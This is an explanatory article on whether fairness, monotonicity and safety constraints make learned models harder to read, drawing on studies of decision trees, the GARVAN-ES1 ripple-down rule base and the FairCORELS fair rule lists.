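# Whether added safety constraints erode the interpretability of learned models

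## What makes a model readable and where a constraint can be put

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its output. A model is a procedure that an algorithm has fitted to past cases to answer questions about new ones, such as whether a patient should see a specialist, whether a bank should lend, or how hard a robot should push. Learning algorithms mostly search for the procedure with the fewest errors. The people who deploy the model often have other requirements, for instance that it approve men and women at equal rates, or that the predicted risk never fall as a tumour advances. A constraint is a requirement of this kind, which the model's outputs or structure must meet even if meeting it makes the model less accurate.

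Hospitals and banks tend to want models that they can read and that obey the rules, and there is some reason to suspect that these goals conflict. If the data alone would not have produced the required behaviour, something must be added to produce it, and that addition may be one more thing to read. But a constraint can also make a model easier to read by removing parts that no expert could make sense of. Researchers have seldom measured readability with and without a constraint, so most of the evidence is indirect. Whether a constraint makes a model harder to read depends on what counts as readable and where in the system the constraint goes.

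### What a person reads in each kind of model

A decision tree puts a case through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A reader can explain one prediction by tracing its path down from the top, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes, but has to go through every path to understand the whole model. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees* (Nanfack, Temple and Frénay, 2022) defines a tree's size as its number of nodes and its depth as the number of steps on the longest path from top to leaf.

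A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, learned such lists from the records of people screened for early dementia. One list classifies a patient as normal if the patient has more than 5 years of education and makes fewer than 2 mistakes recalling an address. Otherwise, the patient is normal if they have more than 11 years of education and make fewer than 2 errors reciting the months backward. Otherwise, the patient is normal if they have more than 17 years of education. All other patients are classified as impaired. That is the entire model, though a reader has to remember that each rule applies only to patients who match none of the rules above it.

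In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, so a reader can look at the curves one at a time. In the simplest case, the curves are straight lines. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used such a model to predict apartment prices in New York, and each bathroom added $350,000 to the prediction regardless of the apartment's other features.

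A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and no single weight has a meaning that a reader can look up, so people read a substitute, often a small decision tree fitted to imitate the network. How small the tree can be depends on the task. Cichocki (2025), in *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, trained trees to copy neural controllers for simulated robots. Twelve leaves were enough to match the network at balancing a pole and at swimming. For a hopping robot, a tree with a thousand leaves, which is too many to read, scored about 3,000 against the network's 3,766.

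### Size, plausibility and completeness

Researchers most often measure readability by size, meaning the number of nodes, rules, conditions or curves a reader must go through. Size is easy to count, but whether it tracks what readers experience has to be tested. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) ran the most careful test on trees in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They gave 69 data-mining researchers, staff and students a survey of 98 questions about trees that classify animals, and 52 completed it. Respondents had to classify an animal, work out what would change its class, check a statement against the tree and spot an unusual property. They also rated the difficulty of 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The average rating correlated with the number of leaves at 0.97, with the number of nodes at 0.88 and with depth at only 0.57.

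The biggest factor in answering a question, though, was how far down the tree the reader had to go. Going deeper slowed people down and made the question feel harder, even in the easy classification task, where about 98 percent of answers were right regardless. A big tree can therefore be quick to use if the common cases are near the top. *Falling Trees* (2026) accounts for this by measuring a tree's size as the expected number of tests for a random case. Work on fair trees uses a related count called decision complexity. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large trees, which they did not test with readers.

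Some additions to a model slow readers more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had online workers apply small sets of rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed and the analysis excluded people who failed the practice questions. If these figures carry over to real models, a constraint that introduces a new concept slows readers several times as much as one that adds a line.

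A smaller model is easier to simulate in one's head, which is useful, but its readers won't necessarily catch more of its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone the same price predictions but varied whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether its formula was visible. People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-input version. When the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected it less. The researchers suspect information overload, because the gap nearly disappeared when they added a note pointing out the odd layout.

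A model is plausible if a domain expert can make sense of each part of it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) describe a model that anyone can apply but that makes no sense, in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. They call fit with existing knowledge "justifiability" and use "plausibility" for whether a user accepts the model. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a model may predict better survival at a later stage of cancer than at an earlier one, with everything else about the patient held fixed. The researchers surveyed clinicians about what they expected and turned the answers into constraints on a prostate cancer model.

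A constraint that lengthens a model does not necessarily make it less convincing to its users, because people sometimes find longer rules more plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowd workers 158 pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases, and collected 1,002 judgments of which was more plausible. People preferred the longer rules on two of the four topics (quality of life in cities, and poisonous mushrooms) and did not prefer the shorter rules on the other two. Some of this came from misreading the word "and". Among people who had passed test questions on its logical meaning, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. The participants were laypeople, so the result is weak evidence about specialists, but the same paper describes a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because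 the rules were too short.

Completeness is whether what a person reads accounts for everything the deployed system does. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system, by Kulesza and colleagues, in which completeness mattered for whether people formed an accurate picture of how the system worked. Completeness fails most obviously with stand-in models. Nanfack and colleagues point out that a tree fitted to imitate a fair neural network can itself be unfair if the fitting includes no fairness requirement. Someone reading that tree would then be wrong about whether the network is fair, which is the property the constraint was meant to secure.

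### Three places for a constraint

A constraint in training is one that the learning algorithm must respect while it searches for a model. The dementia rules are a simple example. A program called FOCL builds each rule by adding one test at a time, choosing the test that best separates impaired people from normal ones. Pazzani and colleagues had the user declare a direction for each input (for example, more errors on a question can only point towards impairment), and FOCL rejected every candidate test that ran the other way. This is a hard constraint because FOCL cannot produce a rule that violates it. Nanfack (2022), in *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability*, also develops soft enforcement, in which the learner weighs violations against accuracy, so some may remain.

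A later edit, or patch, changes a finished model so that it meets a constraint. The editor might replace the answer at one leaf of a tree or insert an exception above an existing rule. Readers can still see the whole model, but it gets harder to read as exceptions accumulate, because each one adds material and later ones have to be written around earlier ones.

An outside filter is a separate component that blocks or replaces a model's outputs and leaves the model unchanged. Examples include guardrails on chat models and shields, which are lists of the safe actions in each state that engineers compute from a model of the environment. With a filter added, the model alone no longer explains everything the system does, so a person who wants a full explanation also has to read the filter, if it is readable. Counting the model's nodes or rules misses this effect because the filter doesn't change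 them.

Constraints also differ in what they restrict, which is separate from where they are placed. In their survey, Nanfack and colleagues sort constraints on decision trees into those on structure, such as a cap on size or depth; those on attributes (the inputs), such as monotonicity and fairness; and those on instances (individual cases), such as robustness. Not every constraint makes a model harder to read, because a cap on size is itself a constraint. The survey cites work by Bessiere and colleagues in which such a cap halved the size of trees and improved their accuracy. The open question is whether constraints that people impose for other purposes, such as safety, make models less readable.

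### Fairness rules as stand-ins for safety rules

Much of the evidence on small readable models concerns fairness. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a positive decision such as granting a loan, $Y=1$ for a person who would in fact repay, and $A$ for the group the person belongs to. Statistical parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

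Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0$$

If 60 percent of one group would repay a loan and 40 percent of another would, a perfectly accurate lender satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity. In practice, researchers allow a small gap between the two groups' rates rather than requiring them to be equal.

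Fairness can stand in for safety because both kinds of rule impose a condition on outputs that a learner optimizing only for accuracy would not have met. Fairness is also convenient to study because public lending data record outcomes and group membership, so anyone can compute the gap between groups. The logic of adding a constraint therefore carries over in full, but the size of the effect does not. Statistical parity is a condition on averages, so no single decision violates it, and a learner can satisfy it by changing its answers for many different sets of people. A typical safety rule applies case by case. "Never give this drug to a patient with that allergy" takes one line at the top of a rule list and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. Other safety rules, such as refusing harmful requests or keeping the same answer under any small disturbance to an image, are far harder to write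 down in terms of the inputs. A result on fair trees is therefore good evidence that a safety rule can make a model larger, but poor evidence of how much larger.

### Size against error

Take all models of one kind with size at most $k$, and let $E(k)$ be the lowest error that any of them reaches. Let $E_C(k)$ be the lowest error among those that also meet a constraint $C$. Every model in the constrained pool is in the unconstrained pool too, and the minimum over part of a pool cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole of it. Hence, at every size limit,

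$$E_C(k) \ge E(k)$$

The constraint never reduces the model size needed to reach a given error, because any model that satisfies the constraint is also available without it. Algorithms that learn fair rule lists are a real example.

The inequality does not mean that constrained models come out larger. Learners for readable models usually minimise error plus a penalty on size, and they stop adding rules when the next one lowers the error by less than the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule and the lowest errors are these (the numbers are invented):

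| Rules | Error without constraint | With penalty added | Error under constraint | With penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.255 | **0.275** |
| 3 | 0.18 | **0.21** | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.215 | 0.249 | 0.289 |

The constraint shortens the learner's list from 3 rules to 2 but raises its error from 0.18 to 0.255. Reaching an error of 0.25 now takes 3 rules instead of 1, even though a count of the returned rules would suggest that the constraint had made the model more readable. The constrained list is shorter because a further rule would reduce the error by less than the penalty for adding it. If the constrained errors were instead 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, each extra rule would reduce the error by more than its penalty, and the learner would return all 4 rules, more than it does without the constraint. A comparison of model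 sizes is therefore hard to interpret without the errors.

The two sides of the inequality are equal whenever one of the best models of a given size already meets the constraint. This may be common on small datasets. Pazzani and colleagues describe an exhaustive search that found more than 25,000 different trees consistent with the same 20 training examples. With so many equally good trees, a learner can often satisfy an expert without fitting the training data any worse. In *Falling Trees*, though, the number of near-optimal trees tended to shrink as a penalty pushed the trees towards the shape of a rule list, which presumably makes it less likely that one of them meets a further constraint.

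The inequality applies to the best possible models, which most learners do not find, and this affects how experiments should be read. Finding the tree with the lowest error is NP-complete, as Nanfack and colleagues note, so the standard algorithms choose one test at a time, with no guarantee of finding the best tree. A constraint can steer such a learner away from a bad choice. It can also keep the learner from fitting noise, which lowers the error on new cases even where the error on the training data rises.

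Both may have happened with the dementia rules. Pazzani and colleagues ran FOCL 50 times with and without the constraints on direction, training on 210 patients and testing on 105 others. The unconstrained lists averaged 4.65 tests, of which 2.13 contradicted medical knowledge. One list classed a patient as normal partly because the patient did not know the date. The constrained lists averaged 4.30 tests and had no violations. Accuracy was 90.7 percent with the constraints and 90.6 percent without them. This is about as favourable an outcome as a constraint could have, but it depended on the constraints being true of the disease. When the researchers reversed all of them, so that greater age counted against dementia, accuracy fell to 88.1 percent.

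## A thyroid-diagnosis rule base corrected case by case

GARVAN-ES1 was a program that added clinical comments to thyroid test reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. People wrote its rules, and a Sydney laboratory used it routinely from 1984, on about 6,000 reports a year. It was one of the first four medical expert systems (programs that apply rules obtained from specialists) to reach routine use, according to Richards in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (2009). Its maintainers kept correcting the rules as new cases exposed mistakes. By the time Gaines and Compton described it in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (1995), it had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and had become difficult to maintain.

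Each correction patched a model that people could read, and adding a safety rule to a finished rule base would require a similar patch. But each correction replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one, so none was a constraint in the strict sense. The history is good evidence about how patching affects the size of a rule base, but only indirect evidence about safety rules. Nobody tested how well people could read the rules before and after the corrections, so size has to stand in for readability.

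### Why changing one rule disturbed others

In an ordinary rule base, any rule can fire if a case meets its conditions. Suppose one rule gives diagnosis 32 to patients with low readings on two thyroid tests. A specialist then finds that patients who also have a high reading on a third test should get diagnosis 11. Adding a rule for diagnosis 11 is not enough, because the old rule still fires on the same patients. Someone has to add "and the third reading is not high" to the old rule, then check every patient whose diagnosis depended on the old wording. If a later correction separates diagnosis 15 from diagnosis 11, the rule for 11 needs another condition too. Rules therefore get longer as more are added, and a small change to one can have large effects elsewhere.

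Compton and Jansen (1990), describing the maintenance of GARVAN-ES1, traced the trouble to how experts explain their decisions. They argued that experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it. "The third reading is high" is a good reason to prefer diagnosis 11 to diagnosis 32 for a patient whose first two readings are low. As a standalone rule, it would also apply to many patients the expert never had in mind, so the maintainer has to add the missing context to the rule, one condition at a time.

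### How ripple-down rules contain a correction

Compton and Jansen's solution, ripple-down rules, stores each reason in the context where the specialist gave it. A rule can have two links to other rules. If a case meets the rule's conditions, the program takes the rule's diagnosis as its provisional answer and follows the "if-true" link to look for exceptions. Otherwise, it keeps its previous answer and follows the "if-false" link to an alternative rule. When there are no more links, the program gives the diagnosis from the last rule whose conditions held. The first rule has no conditions and gives diagnosis 00, no thyroid disorder, so every case gets an answer.

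Gaines and Compton work through the correction of case 41, a woman with low T3 (a thyroid hormone), a low free thyroxine index (an estimate of another thyroid hormone) and high TSH (the hormone that stimulates the thyroid). The program starts from "no thyroid disorder". The next rule, for diagnosis 46, doesn't apply because she doesn't have high T3. The rule after that requires low T3 and a low free thyroxine index, so the diagnosis becomes 32. That rule has an exception for high TSH, which changes the diagnosis to 11. The exception has no further exceptions, so the final diagnosis is 11, but the correct one is 15.

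The new rule has to go underneath the rule that gave diagnosis 11. Only one earlier patient, case 25, had received a diagnosis from that rule, so the specialist compares her record with that of case 41. The records differ in three relevant ways: only the woman in case 41 is sick, only case 25 has the "ovulatory" label, and only case 41 has a borderline TSH entry. Any of these differences would separate the two cases. The specialist chooses the first, and the new rule is "if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15". Case 25 keeps diagnosis 11 because that patient was not sick.

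The program tests this rule only after the rule for diagnosis 11 has held, so the correction cannot affect a patient who was getting any other diagnosis. The old rule does not need rewording. Richards explains that in the pure form of the method, people never change or delete a rule.

The containment makes individual rules harder to understand, because "if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15" makes no sense alone. It means that a sick patient with low T3, a low free thyroxine index and high TSH gets diagnosis 15. Richards says that an explanation has to include the conditions of every rule along the path. A short rule deep in the structure can therefore take longer to understand than its length suggests, much as readers were slower with deeper trees in the study by Piltaver and colleagues.

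The method also does not guarantee that earlier correct diagnoses stay the same. The old rule may have diagnosed many patients correctly, and an exception that is too broad will change some of those diagnoses. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (1998), describe a version that compares the new case with only one stored case, the one that led to the faulty rule. When they reran old cases through rule bases built by correction, some came out wrong, though always at a rate well below the error rate on new cases. The structure limits which cases a correction can affect, but someone still has to check those cases.

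Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form. The new version had about 550 rules, simpler than the original 650, and development sped up from about two rules a day to ten an hour. Some of that speedup may have come from doing the job a second time. But a different way of patching produced a smaller rule base for the same task, so at least part of the original's complexity came from how people had patched it.

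### Relearning the rules from the same cases

The rebuild used a stored set of 9,514 cases, which made a more informative comparison possible. Gaines and Compton gave the same cases to Induct, an algorithm that learns ripple-down rules automatically. Induct picks the most common diagnosis not already serving as the default and builds a rule for it one condition at a time. It chooses the condition that makes the rule's success hardest to explain by luck. If a fraction $p$ of the cases have the diagnosis, and a rule selects $s$ cases and is right about $c$ of them, the probability of doing at least as well by selecting $s$ cases at random is

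$$r = \sum_{i=c}^{s} \binom{s}{i} p^i (1-p)^{s-i}$$

If 20 percent of patients have the diagnosis, a rule that selects five patients and is right about all of them has $r = 0.2^5 = 0.00032$. A looser rule that selects ten and is right about six has $r \approx 0.0064$, so Induct chooses the stricter one. It stops adding conditions when the improvement from the next one could too easily be due to chance. It then repeats the procedure on the cases the rule gets wrong, to find exceptions, and on the cases the rule does not cover, to find alternatives.

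Induct took 154 seconds to produce 174 rules that diagnosed all 9,514 cases correctly, while the version built by hand had 550 rules. Gaines and Compton consider the number of conditions a better measure than the number of rules, because a designer can get the same answers from a few broad rules with many exceptions or from narrower rules with fewer exceptions. The relearned version had 478 conditions and the handmade one had 731. Relearning removed about two-thirds of the rules but only about one-third of the conditions, and the drop in conditions is the better estimate of how much it reduced the amount to read.

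Gaines and Compton attribute the difference to the information available to the specialist and to Induct. The specialist saw one wrong case at a time and tended to add the smallest distinction that would fix it, averaging 1.3 conditions per rule. Induct could use statistics on all the relevant cases before producing any rules, and its rules had about twice as many conditions each. A specialist who knew which cases were coming might have written some of those broader distinctions at the start.

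Induct's smaller rule base was no worse on new cases, so the extra conditions in the handmade one apparently did not improve accuracy. After learning from the first 8,000 cases, Induct produced 195 rules that made errors on 2.31 percent of the other 1,514, compared with 2.8 percent for the handmade rules. That is about 35 errors against 42, a small enough gap that Gaines and Compton call the results similar.

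This comparison mixes two differences, because the handmade rules were both written by a person and built by patching. Kang and colleagues came closer to separating the two by replacing the specialist with a program. This simulated expert started with an empty rule base and corrected it case by case, taking its reasons from rules that Induct had already learned from the full data. They tested it on thyroid, chess and tic-tac-toe data, with nine random orderings of each. The rule bases that Induct learned directly were always smaller than the patched ones, and in earlier simulations they had been about half the size. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the simulated expert had a compact set of rules to consult. But it sometimes had to choose conditions at random when none of its reasons fitted, so a real specialist would probably add fewer unnecessary rules.

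Kang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it is "perfectly adequate merely to keep patching errors with local corrections". They were judging by errors and maintenance work, and patching did well on both. The extra length matters more to someone who has to read the whole rule base.

Removing repetition from a patched rule base may not eliminate much of that length. Because each patch is local, the same knowledge can end up in several places. Suryanto, Richards and Compton (1999), in *The automatic compression of multiple classification ripple down rule knowledge based systems*, tried to remove such repetition from a pathology rule base and found few opportunities to shorten it. This is compatible with the Induct result, because relearning can replace the specialist's basic distinctions with different ones that happen to give the same answers on the recorded cases, whereas removing duplicates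 keeps the original distinctions.

### Exceptions can make a model shorter

The penalty for patching also depends on the model used for comparison. On the same 8,000 thyroid cases, ID3, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, produced the equivalent of 502 rules and made errors on 2.71 percent of the remaining cases. ID3 had all the data at once, as Induct did, yet it produced almost as many rules as the specialist's 550. The handmade rule base seems excessively long only when compared with the output of a learner that can also write exceptions.

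A small example about contact lenses shows why exceptions help. The task is to choose hard lenses, soft lenses or none for 24 types of patient. Gaines and Compton give a conventional solution with 9 rules and 25 conditions. The ripple-down version makes identical decisions with 5 rules and 8 conditions, and is easy to state in words. By default, a patient gets no lenses. Patients with normal tear production and no astigmatism get soft lenses, unless they are short-sighted and have age-related loss of near focus. Other patients with normal tear production get hard lenses if they are short-sighted or young.

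The conventional version needs four rules to identify who gets no lenses. The default makes three of them unnecessary, and the fourth remains as an exception to the rule for soft lenses. The exception removes more conditions, because the rule for soft lenses can be broad and slightly wrong if the exception corrects it. On 647 chess positions, the same format reduced 15 rules with 48 conditions to 9 rules with 16 conditions, again with no errors. Gaines and Compton judged both shorter versions easier to understand, though they did not test this with readers.

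Adding an exception to a rule base can therefore be the most concise way to state a requirement. The thyroid rule base grew long because its maintainers added hundreds of exceptions in the order patients arrived and never reorganised them.

### What relearning would lose

Relearning requires labelled cases, and often there are too few. *Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton and Kang, 2021) recommends the method for problems where there is not enough data for machine learning and suitable data would cost too much to obtain. A specialist can write a rule after seeing one patient. Specialists also introduce new concepts as they write rules, while Induct can only combine attributes already in the database.

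The need for labelled cases matters more for safety than it did for thyroid diagnosis. Every correction to GARVAN-ES1 dealt with a real patient, so Induct could learn the right behaviour from the corrected record. A rule against a dangerous drug combination may have no recorded case to support it, because doctors avoid the combination. Nothing in the past cases would then lead an algorithm that relearned the rule base to keep that rule. Someone would have to impose it as a constraint in training, as algorithms that learn fair rule lists impose fairness constraints alongside a penalty on length.

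Relearning the rules does not end the need for corrections either. Gaines and Compton took a larger set of 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990 and divided it by date into eight equal blocks. Rules learned from one block were wrong about 3.8 to 8.2 percent of the next. Rules from the first block were wrong about 4.3 percent of the second and 14.1 percent of the fifth. The hospital had changed its procedures in 1984, and rules learned from older cases no longer fitted. Gaines and Compton suggest that specialists build and correct the rules by hand while data are scarce, and that an algorithm later condense them without changing how people use and maintain the system. The algorithm could then remove some of the excess patches, provided that the accumulated cases cover everything the patches were for.

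### Rule bases with thousands of rules

Laboratories later built much larger rule bases by correction. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to Compton and Kang's book, describes PEIRS, a system that commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It started with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, written by a trainee pathologist. People who had worked on PEIRS then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, in which Compton owns a small share. Its customers use more than 800 rule bases. The largest has about 16,000 rules, roughly 25 times as many as GARVAN-ES1 had when it became hard to maintain.

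A pathologist typically needs a minute or two to add a rule, and Richards reports that this time does not depend on the size of the rule base. In one rule base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years, pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. Adding a rule is quick because the pathologist has already noticed what is wrong with the report and only has to point to it. It requires understanding only one path, so these figures don't show whether anyone could understand all 16,000 rules.

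Some of the growth comes from covering more conclusions. According to Compton and Kang, some of these rule bases can give hundreds or even thousands of different conclusions, whereas GARVAN-ES1 had 60 diagnoses. Some of the growth is also repetition, because the commercial systems allow several conclusions per patient. A case can therefore reach the same wrong conclusion by several paths, and each path needs its own exception. Richards describes software that lets the user write the first patch and then adds the others automatically. This saves the pathologist time but still leaves more rules for a reader to go through.

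Engineers have also used ripple-down rules to correct systems that are not themselves built from rules. According to Compton's home page, the other system's answer becomes the default, and a ripple-down rule overrides it where someone has found an error. Researchers have applied this to duplicate-invoice detection and, in 2023, to a machine-learned model of credit risk. The rules change only the system's answers, so a person can read every correction and still not know how the system reached the answers that nobody has corrected.

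## Rule lists learned under a fairness constraint

A model trained under a constraint does not need to be patched afterward to meet it. Rule lists show fairly directly how such training affects readability. A program called CORELS searches for the best possible rule list, and a variant called FairCORELS runs the same search under a fairness limit. The FairCORELS paper presents lists learned with and without the limit, from the same data and with the same penalty on length. It did not test the lists on readers, so the comparison covers only their size and whether their rules make sense.

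### How CORELS finds the best list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, were responding to the use of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They wanted to know whether a model that anyone could read would predict as well. To settle that, they needed the best readable model. For a list of $K$ rules followed by a default answer, CORELS minimises

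$$\text{error} + \lambda K$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. The rules use conditions from a stock prepared in advance, and each rule gives the answer that is right for most of the people it catches.

Trying every list would take too long, since 166 conditions give about 730 million ordered ways to pick four. CORELS instead uses branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list once no extension of it could beat the best list found so far. This works because later rules never affect people who match an earlier rule, so they can't correct the earlier rules' mistakes. The error from those mistakes, plus $\lambda$ for each rule so far, is therefore a lower bound on the objective of every longer list that begins with the same rules.

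Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the best complete list so far has an objective of 0.335 (the numbers are invented). If the first three rules of another list already misclassify 33.3 percent of all defendants, its bound is 0.333 + 0.003 = 0.336. CORELS discards that list and every other list that begins with the same three rules.

CORELS also discards rules that apply to too few people to offset the penalty for adding them. When two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the more accurate one. Once it has examined or eliminated every possible list, it can certify that its best list is optimal. Angelino and colleagues report that it usually finds that list within seconds and certifies it within about ten minutes. One three-rule list for the COMPAS data predicts that a defendant will reoffend if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with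 two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Such lists were about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS tool.

### Accepting only fair lists

FairCORELS, described in *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues, 2019), changes one step of this search. It accepts a list as its new best only if the list lowers the objective and its unfairness is within the limit. It still tries to extend lists that exceed the limit, because another rule might make them fair.

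Adding a fairness constraint doesn't change the penalty on length. Aïvodji and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, so an extra rule has to raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points to be worth adding. That means classifying about 30 more people correctly in their income data, or 5 more in their COMPAS data. The constraint could still make a list longer, because FairCORELS will add a rule that lowers accuracy if no shorter list is fair enough.

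However, the search itself may favour short lists. FairCORELS discards partial lists by comparing them with the best fair list found so far. That list tends to have a higher objective than the best list overall, so FairCORELS discards fewer partial lists and has more to search. Aïvodji and colleagues stopped each search when it had stored 4 million partial lists, so the results may not be optimal. In two of their four search orders, all shorter lists come before any longer ones, so a search that stops early in either order may never reach a better, longer list.

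### The published lists side by side

The first dataset, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the fairness limit applies to the gap between men and women. FairCORELS could not use gender as an input. These are the lists it learned without a constraint and with a limit on statistical parity:

| Rule | No constraint | Statistical parity |
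|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gain of at least $5,119: high | Capital gain of at least $5,119: high |
| 2 | Single: low | Not in a professional job: low |
| 3 | Private employer and bachelor's degree: high | Over 50 hours a week and private employer: low |
| 4 | Master's degree or doctorate: high | Aged 36 to 61: high |
| 5 | Capital loss of $1,882 to $1,978: high | |
| Everyone else | Low | Low |
| Accuracy | 0.829 | 0.801 |
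| Unfairness | 0.091 | 0.019 |

The constraint reduced the gap in positive predictions by almost four-fifths and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The list shrank from 5 rules with 6 conditions to 4 rules with 5 conditions.

The second dataset contains the COMPAS records of defendants in Florida. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, and the groups are African-American and Caucasian defendants. Here the constraint is equalized odds:

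| Rule | No constraint | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 3 priors: yes | No juvenile misdemeanours and 1 prior: no |
| 2 | Man aged 21 or 22: yes | No juvenile crimes and aged 26 to 45: no |
| 3 | Aged 18 to 20: yes | No juvenile crimes and no priors: no |
| 4 | Aged 23 to 25 with 2 or 3 priors: yes | |
| Everyone else | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | 0.681 | 0.591 |
| Unfairness | 0.217 | 0.048 |

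The unfairness of 0.217 is the average of a 0.212 gap in true positive rates and a 0.222 gap in false positive rates. The constrained list has one fewer rule, but both lists have 6 conditions, so they take equally long to read. Accuracy falls by 9 points, much more than on Adult.

Aïvodji and colleagues also give lists for four other fairness definitions, and for each of the two definitions above on the other dataset. Of the 12 constrained lists, 5 have fewer rules than the unconstrained list for the same data and 7 have the same number. None has more than one extra condition. The shorter lists are consistent with the size-error inequality because they also make more errors.

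These are single examples from a capped search, and Aïvodji and colleagues do not report average lengths. Small differences in accuracy between the lists are also unreliable. On Adult, the list constrained to have equal true positive rates has the same five rules as the unconstrained list, but the capital-loss rule is third instead of fifth. It moved past only rules that also predict "high", so the two lists make the same prediction for every person. Their reported accuracies still differ (0.823 and 0.829), presumably because they come from different samples of the data. The drops of 2.8 and 9 points are much larger than this 0.6-point difference.

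### Short lists with rules that make little sense

The third rule of the fair Adult list applies only to people in professional jobs, because the second rule already covers everyone else. In effect, it predicts a low income for professionals in private firms who work more than 50 hours a week, which is the opposite of what someone who knows about pay would expect. The rule probably helps satisfy the fairness constraint because most of these people in the 1994 data were men, so predicting a low income for them brings men's rate of positive predictions closer to women's.

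The constrained COMPAS list has a similar problem. A 30-year-old with ten prior offences and no juvenile record matches the second rule, so the list predicts no further offence. A 50-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile record matches no rule, so the list defaults to predicting that they will reoffend. The unconstrained list gives the more believable prediction in both cases.

Such a list is still readable for someone who only wants to know what it will predict, because the list is the whole model. But a reader who takes the third Adult rule as a claim about pay will be misled. To make sense of the rule, they have to know that the list was learned under a fairness constraint, which does not appear in the list itself. They can at least see the odd rule and object to it, whereas in a neural network trained under the same constraint, the same adjustment would be spread over many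 weights.

Constraints made the dementia rules learned by Pazzani and colleagues more plausible because the constraints were true of the disease. A fairness constraint that requires equal rates of high predicted income across groups does not match incomes in the United States in 1994, so a list can meet it only by departing from what the data show, and some of the departures look strange. Unconstrained lists can also contain strange rules. Without any fairness limit, FairCORELS learned a rule that predicts a high income after a capital loss of $1,882 to $1,978, which would puzzle most readers.

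### Fair rule sets

In *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023) measured the average size of rule sets at different fairness limits, which the FairCORELS examples cannot show. A rule set is unordered and gives a positive answer if a case matches any of its rules, so a reader can check each rule without remembering the ones above it. Their program starts with a few rules, repeatedly calculates which missing rule would help most and adds it, then picks the best combination that meets the fairness limit. The user limits size by setting a maximum complexity, defined as the number of rules plus the number of conditions in them, and the program applies no separate penalty on size.

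The researchers limited the gap in true positive rates between groups to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01, and averaged complexity over ten splits of each dataset. The third dataset, Default, concerns credit-card clients in Taiwan:

| Largest allowed gap | Adult | COMPAS | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | 60.1 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| 0.01 | 59.9 | 11.2 | 11.4 |

Complexity rose by about a fifth on all three datasets as the fairness limit went from loosest to tightest. The FairCORELS lists showed the opposite trend, and the difference in method may explain why. FairCORELS penalizes every rule, whereas Lawless and colleagues chose the size that gave the best accuracy at each fairness level, so their program could use more rules whenever these helped.

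Only the COMPAS figures clearly link the increase in complexity to the constraint. Without a fairness limit, the rule sets had an average gap of 0.238 on COMPAS, so limits of 0.1 and 0.01 forced a real change. On Adult, the average gap was already 0.076, so a limit of 0.1 should seldom have changed anything, yet almost the whole increase came between limits of 0.5 and 0.1. On Default, the average gap was 0.013, barely above the tightest limit. The best estimate therefore comes from COMPAS, where complexity rose by 2 units from a base of 9.2, equivalent to one more short rule. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the standard deviation of complexity across splits was as high as 1.8 units.

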